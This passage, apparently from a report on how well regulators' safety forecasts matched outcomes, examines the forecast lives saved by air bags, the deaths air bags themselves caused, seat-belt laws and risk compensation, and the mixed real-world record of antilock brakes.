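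Thompson, Seguí Gómez and Graham (1998), in *Learning from the past*, compared the forecast number of lives saved with the official estimate of about 3,000 a year, based by then on extensive crash data. The forecast ratio is 0.45 using NHTSA's midpoint of 6,670, and 0.33 to 0.68 using the ends of its range. NHTSA's later count of 2,790 lives saved in 2017, when nearly all vehicles had frontal air bags, is consistent with the official estimate. That count includes light trucks, while the 1984 forecast covered only cars, so a ratio for cars alone would be lower.

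Levitt and Porter (2001), economists working separately from NHTSA, also found air bags less effective than most people thought, and found seat belts more effective than most earlier estimates had suggested. Their paper, *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, put the cost of saving a life at about $1.6 million with air bags and $30,000 with belts.

### Three wrong inputs

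A forecast can be wrong because of its model or its inputs. Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, first tried to separate the two by putting 1997 values into NHTSA's 1984 model, but found that the model was no longer valid with those values. They then put the 1984 values into a published 1997 cost-effectiveness model instead. Because the model stayed the same, any difference in the results had to come from the inputs.

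Air bags looked like better value with the 1984 inputs than with real crash data and costs that engineers estimated by taking air-bag systems apart. According to Thompson and colleagues, NHTSA's three main errors were overestimating the effectiveness of air bags, overestimating the rates of death and injury without them, and underestimating how many people would wear belts. They still considered air bags a reasonable investment, and noted that the case counts against the view that regulatory analysis is always biased against safety rules.

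NHTSA's formula for the scenario without belts compares air bags alone with belts at their current rate of use, and it assumes that everyone with an air bag stops wearing a belt. At 12.5% belt use, it predicts that air bags would save far more lives than belts. At 60% belt use, with an air bag that is 14% effective, it predicts about 3,450 additional deaths a year. Thompson and colleagues may have run into a different problem, but this assumption, which had little effect on the result in 1984, would have dominated it in 1997.

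A simplified calculation illustrates how much each input could matter. It is not a reconstruction of their model:

lives saved = *D* × 0.98 × [(1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × 0.55 × *c*]

Here *D* is the number of people who would die each year with neither belts nor bags, and *u* is the share who wear belts. The bag prevents a share *a* of deaths among unbelted people. Belts prevent 45% of the deaths that would otherwise occur among people who wear them, and the bag prevents a share *c* of the remaining 55%. With NHTSA's midpoints, *D* is about 26,000, *u* is 12.5%, *a* is 30% and *c* is 9%. The result is about 6,850 lives saved a year, close to NHTSA's figure of 6,830.

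| Input changed (illustration) | New value | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1984 midpoints | 6,850 |
| Effectiveness only | 14% unbelted, 11% belted | 3,300 |
| Baseline deaths only | 17% lower | 5,700 |
| Belt use only | 60% | 3,800 |
| All three | As above | 1,950 |

The new belt-use rate is roughly what surveys found in the mid-1990s. The lower baseline assumes that front-seat deaths stayed at their 1983 level of about 20,400 instead of rising to 24,560 as NHTSA projected; it is not a measured value for 1997. The combined result of 1,950 covers only cars, and adding light trucks would bring it closer to the official figure of 3,000.

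The effects of the three errors can't be added together. Correcting the inputs one at a time lowers the forecast by 3,550, 1,150 and 3,050 lives, which add up to more than the forecast itself. Higher belt use matters less once the effectiveness figure is correct, because the bag's advantage for unbelted people is then much smaller. Raising belt use to 60% then lowers the forecast by only about 950 lives. The share of the error attributed to belt use therefore depends on the order in which the analyst makes the corrections.

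In the same analysis, NHTSA estimated that state belt laws could raise belt use to between 40% and 70%. The rule would lapse if such laws covered two thirds of the population, which gave states a reason to pass them. But the agency kept belt use at 12.5% for its main air-bag figures. The forecast was partly wrong because many more people came to wear belts (86% in 2012, according to Kahane).

A simple before-and-after comparison could have made the forecast look accurate. The midpoint of NHTSA's 1984 forecast implied that adding air bags would reduce front-seat deaths by about 28%. The agency later found that the risk of death was 23% lower for people in cars with air bags at 1993 belt use than for people in cars without them at 1983 belt use. Much of that reduction came from increased belt use. Crediting all of it to air bags would have given a forecast ratio of about 0.8.

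### Deaths caused by the bags

NHTSA used a computer simulation of a small car crashing at 30 mph, in which the air bag began to inflate after 14 milliseconds and was full after 35. At 30 milliseconds, the dummy's hips had moved less than an inch. The simulation covered small, medium and large dummies, but they all started with their hips at the back of the seat. The bag would still be expanding when it hit someone leaning against the dashboard.

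This danger was well known. In the early 1970s engineers had published experiments with child dummies and animals placed close to inflating bags. In 1984 NHTSA compared the air bag to a drug with great lifesaving potential and limited side effects for some children. It accepted that the bag could put a small number of children at greater risk than the crash would. But it judged that children would rarely be near the dashboard when a bag inflated, and expected new child-seat laws to make this rarer still. Some of the children who later died were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads right next to the bag.

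The required crash test added to the risk. A car had to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a wall, and stopping a body that heavy takes a forceful bag. At a hearing in December 1983, Roger Maugh of Ford said that a passenger bag designed to stop two large dummies needed "a tremendous amount of energy", which endangered people sitting or standing too close. NHTSA responded that it did not consider this a large problem.

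NHTSA thought drivers were safer because the space behind the steering wheel is about the same in small and large cars. This reasoning did not account for differences between drivers. Short people, many of them women, sit closer to the wheel to reach the pedals, and inflating air bags killed some of them in crashes they would otherwise have survived.

NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008 to frontal air bags. Most of the passengers killed were children. That is about 16 deaths a year, too few to make much difference to a national total in the thousands. But NHTSA's 1996 evaluation found that passengers aged 12 or under were more likely to die in cars with a passenger air bag than in cars without one. The 1984 forecast predicted a benefit for front-seat occupants as a group but gave no separate figure for children.

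The forecasting method was also poorly suited to finding this harm. Partyka and Kahane started with people who had died without an air bag and estimated how many a bag would have saved. That sample left out most of the people a bag might kill, such as a child who survived a minor crash without one, so judging the same deaths more accurately would not have solved the problem. In one version of his calculation, Malliaris explicitly assumed that inflating bags caused no new injuries.

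Ricardo Martinez, who led NHTSA when the child deaths became a national issue, came from emergency medicine. According to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), he approached the problem as a doctor would, dealing with the immediate threat to children before broader structural problems. In 1997 NHTSA temporarily let manufacturers use a gentler sled test instead of crashing cars into a wall, which allowed them to make bags that inflate with less force. Most new models had these bags from the 1998 model year, and deaths from inflating bags fell sharply. NHTSA later found that the benefit for adults had not declined, although critics had worried that weaker bags would protect adults less well in severe crashes.

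Later bags either switch off when a child is in the seat or inflate gently enough to be less dangerous. NHTSA had described similar designs in 1984. One used a second inflator that fired only in crashes above 30 mph. Another used a switch in the seat to detect a child and was estimated to cost less than $10. The agency thought manufacturers would need two to five years to put such designs into production, but the 1984 rule did not require them.

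## Seat-belt laws and whether protected drivers take more risk

NHTSA's 1984 air-bag forecast did not allow for people driving differently once they had air bags. The economist Sam Peltzman had already argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers cancelled the whole benefit of the first US vehicle safety standards by taking more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. Seat-belt laws later gave researchers a better test, because they quickly changed how many people were protected without changing the cars. The laws usually saved fewer lives than forecast, but most of the evidence points to causes other than riskier driving.

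### Peltzman's argument

Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains the theory as a trade-off between safety and what Peltzman called driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and recklessness. Drivers want intensity, but more of it raises their chance of dying. A safety device lowers that chance at every level of intensity, so extra speed adds less risk than before. Peltzman therefore expected drivers to choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

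Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's risk of dying is 10 in 100,000 a year and that driving faster would add 4. A device that halves the danger would lower these figures to 5 and 2. An engineer would forecast a fall in risk from 10 to 5. If the driver responds by speeding up, the risk falls only to 7, so the forecast ratio is the actual fall of 3 divided by the predicted fall of 5, or 0.6. The driver is still safer, but pedestrians are worse off because they face a faster car and have no new protection.

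Peltzman's theory therefore predicts more crashes and more deaths outside the car, but not the size of the offset. The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. In the example, the driver's risk would return to 10 and the forecast ratio would be 0. Critics object that Wilde did not explain how to measure the target.

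### The standards of the 1960s

The standards that Peltzman studied required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices, equivalent to a forecast reduction of 17%.

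Peltzman used US data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate what the death rate would have been without the standards, then compared it with the actual rate. He found that the standards saved some car occupants' lives but led to more pedestrian deaths and more crashes with only property damage. His most confident conclusion was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), which would make the forecast ratio zero.

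Peltzman's result depended heavily on his statistical model because the federal standards left no unregulated states for comparison. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* argues that he chose some variables arbitrarily, used others that were correlated with each other and left out important factors. It also reports that his equations for deaths over time, when rebuilt, were too unstable to use for prediction. His comparisons between places gave different effects for important factors than his comparisons over time.

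Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, objected to Peltzman's use of broad death rates and indirect measures of behaviour. When he adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the measures he considered misleading, the results indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, found some offset, but the devices' direct benefit was much larger.

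Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would ask a student who submitted it today to redo it. He added that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the offset in particular cases. This fairly describes Crandall and Graham's result, but in saying it Peltzman also gave up the claim that made the 1975 paper famous, that the offset was complete.

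### Forecasts for belt laws

The simplest forecast for a belt law assumes that people who wear belts and people who don't would crash equally often. If *E* is the effectiveness of a belt and the law raises belt use from *u*₁ to *u*₂, then:

reduction in deaths = *E* × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) ÷ (1 − *E* × *u*₁)

In 1984 NHTSA forecast that belt laws in every state would save 3,220 lives a year if 40% of people wore belts and 6,720 if 70% did. Both figures use 45% for belt effectiveness, the midpoint of NHTSA's estimates. They equal 13% and 27% of the front-seat deaths it projected for 1990. The formula reproduces both totals almost exactly.

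NHTSA considered risk compensation but left it out of its forecast. John Adams, a British professor, had argued that road deaths since 1973 had fallen more in four countries without belt laws than in 13 countries with them. The agency objected that he had counted all road deaths, although car occupants made up only 37% of them in Japan, compared with 72% in the United States. It also cited a study of drivers before and after Newfoundland's 1982 belt law, which found no increase in risky driving.

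The American laws fell well short of the simple forecast. Belt use typically rose from about 16% to 45%. Science Serving Society's *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (1991) assumes belts are 41% effective, so the forecast reduction from that rise in use is 12.7%. Four national evaluations found reductions of 6% to 9% among the people the laws covered, which is a forecast ratio of about 0.5 to 0.7.

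Evaluations of single states were much less reliable. Estimates for New York ranged from a 5% to a 27% reduction, and those for North Carolina from a 5% reduction to a 7% increase. A typical state had a few hundred relevant deaths a year, too few to detect a change of several per cent. Some advocates had promised that deaths would halve, so risk compensation was an appealing explanation when no fall was visible.

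### Who buckles up first

Selective recruitment can produce the same shortfall without anyone driving differently. In a hypothetical country, 1,000 drivers a year would die if nobody wore a belt, and belts would prevent half of those deaths. The drivers are divided into five equal groups, ranked by willingness to wear one. The most willing are the most careful, so fewer of them would die without belts. The simple forecast is that belts will save 100 lives a year in each group that starts wearing them.

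| Rise in belt use | Deaths in the new group without belts | Forecast lives saved | Actual lives saved | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 140 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| 20 to 40% | 170 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 |
| 40 to 60% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 60 to 80% | 230 | 100 | 115 | 1.15 |
| 80 to 100% | 260 | 100 | 130 | 1.30 |

The forecast of 500 lives saved is right for the whole population, but too high for the early adopters and too low for the last adopters. When only the first group wears belts, the other drivers' risk of death is on average 54% higher than the first group's, before counting the belt's protection.

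This gap is close to the real one. Science Serving Society describes seven estimates of how much more often unbelted drivers were involved in crashes or traffic violations than belted drivers. The estimates range from 28% to 86% and average 53%. Four of them come from Michigan, where researchers photographed passing drivers and used the number plates to find their driving records. The difference was smaller in crashes between two vehicles, probably because other people's mistakes caused many of the careful drivers' crashes.

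Evans (1987), in *Estimating Fatality Reductions from Increased Safety Belt Use*, built the 53% figure into a forecast. His formula can be written in two steps. The first gives the share of potential deaths, meaning those that would occur if nobody wore a belt, that falls among belt wearers when belt use is *u*:

*s*(*u*) = (*u* + 0.47*u*³) ÷ 1.47

reduction in deaths = *E* × [*s*(*u*₂) − *s*(*u*₁)] ÷ [1 − *E* × *s*(*u*₁)]

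If everyone crashed equally often, *s*(*u*) would equal *u* and the formula would reduce to the simple one. With Evans's figures, when use rises from 16% to 45%, belts cover only another 22% of potential deaths, even though another 29% of drivers wear them. The forecast falls from 12.7% to 9.7%, which is closer to the measured 6–9% but still too high.

Lower belt use at night may explain the rest. Observers count belt use during the day, but among drivers killed in 1975–1983, those who crashed at night were only 60% as likely to have worn a belt as those who crashed during the day. Science Serving Society found that the forecasts fit well if true belt use is a tenth lower than the daytime figure. The table applies both formulas with and without this correction. In American states with primary enforcement, police can stop a car because someone is unbelted, while in those with secondary enforcement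 they need another reason to stop it.

| Law and assumed belt use | Simple forecast | With selective recruitment | Measured reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US secondary, 16% to 40% | 10.5% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| US primary, 16% to 55% | 17.1% | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| Britain, 40% to 90% | 24.5% | 25.8% | 20% |
| US secondary, a tenth lower | 9.4% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| US primary, a tenth lower | 15.3% | 11.8% | 9.9% |
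| Britain, a tenth lower | 21.6% | 21.2% | 20% |

Britain's law of January 1983 reached many of the reluctant drivers that American laws missed. After the correction for night driving, the simple forecast is close for Britain but far too high for the American laws, as we would expect from selective recruitment. If newly belted drivers took more risks, the British result should also have fallen well short of the forecast, since about half of all drivers there had just started wearing belts.

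The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the size of the correction was chosen after the results were known. If people wear belts only 60% as often at night as by day, and half of deaths occur at night, true use is about a fifth below the daytime figure. Most of the forecasts that include selective recruitment are then too low. The 53% gap also comes from a population with 14% belt use, so the curve at other levels of use is assumed.

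### Deaths outside the car

Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists provide a more direct test of whether belted drivers become more reckless. Reckless driving should increase these deaths, but selective recruitment should not affect them. Wagenaar and colleagues (1988) found that in the first eight American states with belt laws, deaths among front-seat occupants fell by 8.7% relative to distance driven. Death rates did not change for people outside the car or in the back seat. The back-seat result is especially informative because those passengers share the driver's risks, but most of the laws did not require them to wear a belt.

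*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data on belt use and deaths from all 50 states and Washington, DC, between 1983 and 1997. A simple comparison of states is misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. It shows more deaths both inside and outside cars in states with higher belt use, which looks like strong evidence for Peltzman's claim that protected drivers take more risk.

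Cohen and Einav first compared each state with itself over time, which reversed the result for car occupants. They then used only the changes in belt use attributable to the laws, which roughly doubled the estimated benefit of belts. This method works if the timing of a law is unrelated to other causes of deaths. They found no sign that legislatures were responding to earlier trends. Secondary laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary laws by about 22, and each extra point saved about 136 lives a year.

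Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to the government's target of 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, which is 27% to 54% of the official forecast of 5,536. They attribute the gap to the official figure for belt effectiveness, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, a measure that did not match the roadside surveys used for the national rate.

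However, Cohen and Einav's estimate may be too low for this comparison. It comes mostly from laws that took effect when belt use was much lower, and selective recruitment predicts larger gains from the last people to buckle up. They found no evidence that the benefit per percentage point changed as use rose. But only five states had belt use above 80% even in 1998, so the data contain little information about the most reluctant drivers.

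The estimated effect on deaths outside the car was not statistically significant. In one version of the analysis, the 95% range for a 10% rise in belt use runs from about 2.8% fewer of these deaths to 2.0% more. About 5,000 people outside cars and 35,000 inside them died each year, so even a 2.0% increase would cancel only about a fifth of the lives saved. Any extra danger that belted drivers created for themselves is already included in the estimate for car occupants.

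When Cohen and Einav related deaths directly to the laws, however, primary enforcement was associated with about 8% more deaths outside the car. They could not explain this increase, which disappeared when they analysed the death rate instead of its logarithm. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study and extended the data to 2019. They found that primary laws reduced car occupants' deaths by 5% to 9%, while secondary laws had a weaker effect that depended on the model. The increase in deaths outside the car was no longer statistically significant with the added years. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four analyses linked upgrades from secondary to primary enforcement with more deaths outside the car. A small amount of risk compensation is therefore still possible.

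*An exploration of the offset hypothesis* (2006) offers more support for Peltzman. It used data on individual drivers and found that air bags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, from which it inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. For air bags, the collision result is weak evidence of such a trade, because air bags can't prevent collisions and the result would be the same if drivers hadn't changed their behavior. The study also found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have these devices, so selective recruitment also complicates the comparison.

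The most worrying figures come from Britain. Two statisticians, Harvey and Durbin (1986), used monthly casualty data to estimate how many casualties there would have been without the seat-belt law, according to Science Serving Society.

| Road users | Change in deaths | Change in deaths and serious injuries combined |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | −18% | −23% |
| Front-seat passengers | −25% | −30% |
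| Rear-seat passengers | +27% | +3% |
| Pedestrians | +8% | −0.5% |
| Cyclists | +13% | +5% |

The increases in pedestrian and cyclist deaths were borderline statistically significant and about the size expected from risk compensation. Without the night-time correction, the simple forecast for drivers was a 24.5% reduction. If driving had become 8% more dangerous, the reduction would have been 18.5%, almost exactly what Harvey and Durbin found.

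But they were reluctant to blame driver behaviour, partly because of the injury figures. If drivers were hitting more pedestrians, serious injuries should have risen as well, but none of the increases in the combined column was statistically significant. Faster driving could make collisions deadlier without making them much more common, so the injury figures weaken the case for risk compensation but don't rule it out.

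Rear-seat deaths probably rose because some passengers moved to the back seat, which the law did not cover, to avoid wearing a belt, rather than because driving became more dangerous. That would also help explain why deaths fell more among front-seat passengers than among drivers. Science Serving Society adds that if driving had become 27% more dangerous, belts would have had to be implausibly effective for drivers' deaths to fall by 18%. The required effectiveness is about 55%, well above its figure of 41%.

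### How effective a belt is

Levitt and Porter considered an effectiveness of 55% plausible and attributed the lower estimates in earlier studies partly to a bias in the crash data. The national database covers only crashes in which someone died. Suppose that in each of 100 two-car crashes, one driver would die without a belt and the other would survive either way. If none of the endangered drivers wears a belt, the database contains 100 crashes and 100 deaths. If all of them wear belts that are 50% effective, it contains 50 crashes and 50 deaths. In both cases, the endangered driver dies in every recorded crash, so the belts appear to have no effect.

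Levitt and Porter corrected for this selection bias by studying only crashes in which someone in the other vehicle died, because those crashes enter the database whether or not a seat belt saves the driver. For cars, the correction roughly doubled the estimated effectiveness of seat belts, which was 20% to 35% in the raw data. Their final estimates for all vehicles ranged from 50% to 76%, compared with the usual estimates of 45% to 50%.

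Misreported belt use creates the opposite bias, because some people who survive with little or no injury are wrongly recorded as having worn a belt, which makes belts look more effective than they are. NHTSA compared police records with data recorders in the vehicles and found that over-reporting continued. Too few fatal crashes have recorder data for a new estimate, so the agency still uses its existing estimate of about 45% for car drivers. Levitt and Porter warn that their figures may not apply outside the severe two-vehicle crashes they studied.

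The British result suggests that Levitt and Porter's overall estimate of 60% is probably too high for crashes in general. With that figure, the simple formula predicts that Britain's law would reduce deaths by about 39%, twice the measured 20%. Risk compensation could explain the whole gap only if driving had become about a third more dangerous, but pedestrian deaths rose by only 8% and cyclist deaths by 13%.

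## Antilock brakes on the test track and in traffic

Antilock brakes performed very well on the test track, but their net effect on fatal crashes in traffic was close to zero. One of several possible reasons is risk compensation, in which drivers offset the extra safety by driving faster or following more closely. Drivers have a more obvious opportunity to do this with antilock brakes than with seat belts, because antilock brakes change how a car stops and steers, while seat belts do nothing until a crash happens.

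In an emergency, the average driver brakes either too gently or so hard that the wheels lock and slide. The car goes straight on if the front wheels lock, even if the driver turns the steering wheel, and it can spin if the rear wheels lock. Antilock brakes sense when a wheel is about to lock, then release and reapply the brake on that wheel many times a second. A driver who keeps pressing the pedal firmly gets close to the maximum braking force and can still steer.

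### The stopping tests

NHTSA tested 12 cars and two light trucks with four-wheel antilock brakes in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. Kahane and Dang summarise the results in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009). Drivers braked suddenly and hard on several surfaces, with the system on and off and the vehicle empty and fully loaded. Vehicles turned out of line in 240 of 493 straight-line stops with the system off, and in none of 494 with it on.

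| Surface | Stops in which the vehicle turned, system off | Median change in stopping distance, system on |
|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 6 of 46 | 5% shorter |
| Wet asphalt or concrete | 106 of 276 | 14% shorter |
| Wet road sealant | 72 of 88 | 43% shorter |
| Wet epoxy, about as slippery as ice | 32 of 42 | 10% shorter |
| Gravel | 24 of 41 | 28% longer |

Stops on gravel were longer with antilock brakes because locked wheels push up a ridge of stones that helps slow the car, while wheels that keep turning roll over the stones. Loose snow has a similar effect. In other tests, drivers had to brake hard while following a curve or changing lanes on a slippery surface, and every vehicle with the system on completed the manoeuvre. When the road was more slippery under one side of the vehicle, vehicles often spun halfway round or more with the system off and stayed nearly straight with it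 on.

These results do not translate directly into a number of crashes prevented, because a stop that is 14% shorter may prevent a crash or make no difference. The best-known numerical forecast came from German crash records. Langwieder estimated in 1986 that fitting antilock brakes to every car in Germany would reduce crashes involving injury or heavy damage by 10% to 15%, according to *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000). Langwieder used crashes of cars without antilock brakes, so the forecast, like NHTSA's for air bags, could not account for harm the brakes themselves would cause.

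### The early crash data

General Motors made antilock brakes standard on most of its cars in 1991 and 1992, which allowed NHTSA to compare the same models just before and just after the change. Its first evaluation of cars, in December 1994, used fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993. The control group was collisions between vehicles on dry roads, where the brakes seemed to make little difference. Cars without the brakes had 246 fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads and 1,021 on dry roads. Cars with them had 158 and 858:

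1 − (158 ÷ 858) ÷ (246 ÷ 1,021) = 24%

Antilock brakes appeared to prevent about a quarter of fatal wet-road collisions. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains fell by 27%. But fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road and rolled over or hit a fixed object rose by 28%, which almost cancelled the benefit.

The 28% figure depends on the assumption that antilock brakes did not affect dry-road collisions, which are the control group. If the brakes prevented some of these collisions, the control group would be too small and the increase overstated. But the brakes would have had to prevent about 22% of fatal dry-road collisions to produce the whole increase, which is implausible for a system that shortened stops on dry roads by 5%.

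Other researchers found much the same pattern. In May 1994 a Swedish study had already reported that cars with antilock brakes had relatively more run-off-road crashes and fewer collisions with other vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found the same 28% increase in run-off-road crashes as NHTSA when it studied American fatal crashes from 1993 to 1995. Its models overlapped with NHTSA's, so the match is weaker confirmation than a fully independent result would be.

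### The long-term effect

Kahane and Dang repeated the evaluation with 38,251 records of cars in fatal crashes from 1995 to 2007, ten times as many as the first evaluation used. For 60 models, they compared cars from shortly before and after a large change in the share with antilock brakes. They also corrected for air bags, which many models gained at about the same time. Without this correction, the estimate of lives saved by the brakes would have included lives saved by air bags.

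| Type of crash | Change in cars | Change in light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | −1% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% | +6% (not significant) |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% | +10% (not significant) |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% | −14% |
| All police-reported crashes | −6% | −8% |
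| At-fault collisions with other vehicles, all severities | −17% | −20% |
| The same, on wet, snowy or icy roads | −37% | −36% |

Antilock brakes have almost no net effect on fatal crashes because an increase in run-off-road crashes offsets reductions in other types. The comparison cars, few of which had antilock brakes, had about 4,800 fatal run-off-road crashes, and a 9% increase adds about 430. They also had about 1,700 fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, where a 13% reduction removes about 220, and 6,100 at-fault fatal collisions with other vehicles, where a 4% reduction removes about 245, although the 4% is not statistically significant. Collisions between vehicles make up a much larger share of non-fatal crashes, so antilock brakes clearly reduce non-fatal crashes overall.

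The accuracy of the German forecast therefore depends on which crashes are counted. Kahane and Dang found that crashes with non-fatal injuries fell by about the same percentage as all crashes. Dividing the 6% reduction for cars by the forecast 10–15% gives a forecast ratio of 0.4 to 0.6. The ratio for fatal crashes alone would be 0.1 at most. Both ratios are rough because they compare American results with a German forecast, whose category of heavy damage or injury has no exact match in the American data.

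Broughton and Baughan sent questionnaires to 80,000 owners of nearly new cars in Britain. About 21,000 replied and reported 1,684 accidents. Drivers with antilock brakes had about 10% fewer accidents a year, which seems to match the forecast, but they were also more likely to be middle-aged men and drove further. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, mileage and other factors, the reduction was only 3%, with a 90% range from 12% fewer accidents to 7% more. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from differences in the drivers and how they used their cars. The low response rate and the reliance on drivers' own reports make even the adjusted figure uncertain.

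Insurance data also gave little sign of a large benefit. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, cites a Canadian study that found 9% fewer claims for cars with antilock brakes but a 10% higher average cost per claim. Together, these figures imply almost no change in the total cost of claims.

Evans, who worked for General Motors, also found a side effect of stopping quickly. On wet roads, antilock brakes reduced a car's risk of hitting the vehicle ahead by 32% but raised its risk of being hit from behind by 30%. The 30% increase is only about two standard errors from zero. If it is right, Kahane and Dang's 2009 results may overstate the brakes' benefit, because their control group for fatal crashes included cars struck from behind.

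### Expert drivers and ordinary ones

NHTSA's test drivers were experts who knew to press the pedal hard and steer gently. The agency later tested volunteers who thought they were in a study of normal driving. After the volunteers had spent about 15 minutes on a test track, the experimenters suddenly moved a foam-plastic car into their path. On dry pavement only 32% of the volunteers triggered the antilock system, mostly because the others did not brake hard enough (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*). On wet pavement 97% triggered it, and volunteers with antilock brakes crashed significantly less often than volunteers with ordinary brakes.

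Timid braking can explain why antilock brakes achieve little on dry roads, but not why run-off-road crashes increased, because a car brakes as it would without the system if the system never activates. The increase was also largest on slippery roads, where nearly all the volunteers braked hard enough to activate it.

### Misuse of the pedal

When antilock brakes activate, they make a noise and the pedal vibrates. Some drivers may be alarmed and lift their foot off the pedal, and others may pump it, as drivers with ordinary brakes learned to do on slippery roads. Both responses lose much of the benefit. In a 1998 NHTSA telephone survey, many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did, and 18% did not know whether their vehicle had them.

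From 1995, NHTSA, manufacturers and insurers ran a publicity campaign to teach drivers how to use antilock brakes, with slogans such as "Stomp, stay, and steer". Three studies of crashes from 1995 to 1998 then found no statistically significant increase in cars' run-off-road crashes, and many safety researchers concluded that the problem had been drivers' inexperience with the brakes. But each study covered only two or three years, and none corrected for air bags. Kahane and Dang used 13 years of data, corrected for air bags, and still found a 9% increase.

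The fall from 28% to 9% is consistent with drivers learning to use the brakes, though the two evaluations also used different models and control groups. The British survey supports this explanation more directly, since drivers with antilock brakes had fewer accidents the more they knew about the system. Men aged 55 or under who knew nothing about it had about as many accidents as similar men without it, and those who knew something had fewer. But even the best-informed women had about as many accidents as women without the brakes, and the best-informed older men still had more than older men without them.

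Misuse also doesn't explain why the harm was limited to certain types of crash. Drivers who pump or release the pedal should hit more vehicles ahead as well as more trees, but at-fault collisions with other vehicles on slippery roads fell by more than a third.

In 2002 the economists Harless and Hoffer proposed that drinking drivers were especially bad at using antilock brakes. They found that the early increase in run-off-road crashes was almost entirely among drinking drivers and had disappeared by 1996–1998. Kahane and Dang's data seemed at first to support this, with a 54% increase for drinking drivers and a 1% reduction for others. But the 54% figure depended on a control group of drinking drivers with only 272 crashes without antilock brakes and 205 with them.

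Kahane and Dang thought those counts were more likely due to chance than to people drinking much less when their cars had antilock brakes, so they compared both groups of drivers with the same, much larger control group. The increases were then 9% for drinking drivers and 2% for others. On wet, snowy or icy roads, they were 26% and 23%, so drinking is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Steering off the road

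Antilock brakes may also cause run-off-road crashes because, as engineers intended, they let drivers steer while braking hard. If a frightened driver brakes and jerks the steering wheel, the car may follow the steering off the road, whereas a car with locked front wheels would slide straight ahead, perhaps into the obstacle. This explanation, usually called oversteering, would account for both fewer collisions with other vehicles and more run-off-road crashes.

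NHTSA tested drivers in a simulator and on wet and dry test tracks. Drivers sometimes steered too sharply to avoid a crash, but this rarely took them off the road. However, the tests used an obstacle at a junction, and many fatal run-off-road crashes may begin differently, for example on a fast bend.

The types of crashes that increased also support the idea. Fatal crashes in which the side of a car hit a fixed object rose by 30% overall and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads. Other fatal run-off-road crashes, mostly frontal impacts, rose by only 3% overall. A car that hits a tree with its side was probably sliding sideways. Kahane and Dang point out that hard braking on a wet road uses up most of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start such a slide, which antilock brakes can't correct.

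Light trucks are a useful comparison because many had antilock brakes on only the rear wheels before they got the four-wheel system. The rear-wheel system helps prevent spins, but the driver cannot steer while the front wheels are locked. Compared with no antilock brakes, the rear-wheel system was associated with 4% fewer fatal run-off-road crashes and the four-wheel system with 6% more, a difference of about 10% between the two systems. This difference is consistent with the steering explanation, but neither the 4% nor the 6% is statistically significant.

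Some simpler explanations fit the evidence less well. Longer stopping distances on grass or gravel could make it harder to avoid objects beside the road, but this should have increased frontal impacts at least as much as side impacts. Manufacturers may also have made their cars sportier when they added the brakes. But several models later lost standard antilock brakes, and their run-off-road crashes were again more frequent in the years with the brakes.

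### Taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo

The strongest test of risk compensation was an experiment with Munich taxi drivers that began before antilock brakes were common. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to cabs with and without antilock brakes and collected crash data from 1981 to 1983. They were testing Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which implies that better brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run.

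According to Evans, the two groups had the same overall crash rate but different types of crashes. The crashes that the brakes apparently caused were less severe than the ones they prevented, so total harm probably fell. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also gathered data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes. They identified six ways drivers offset the benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

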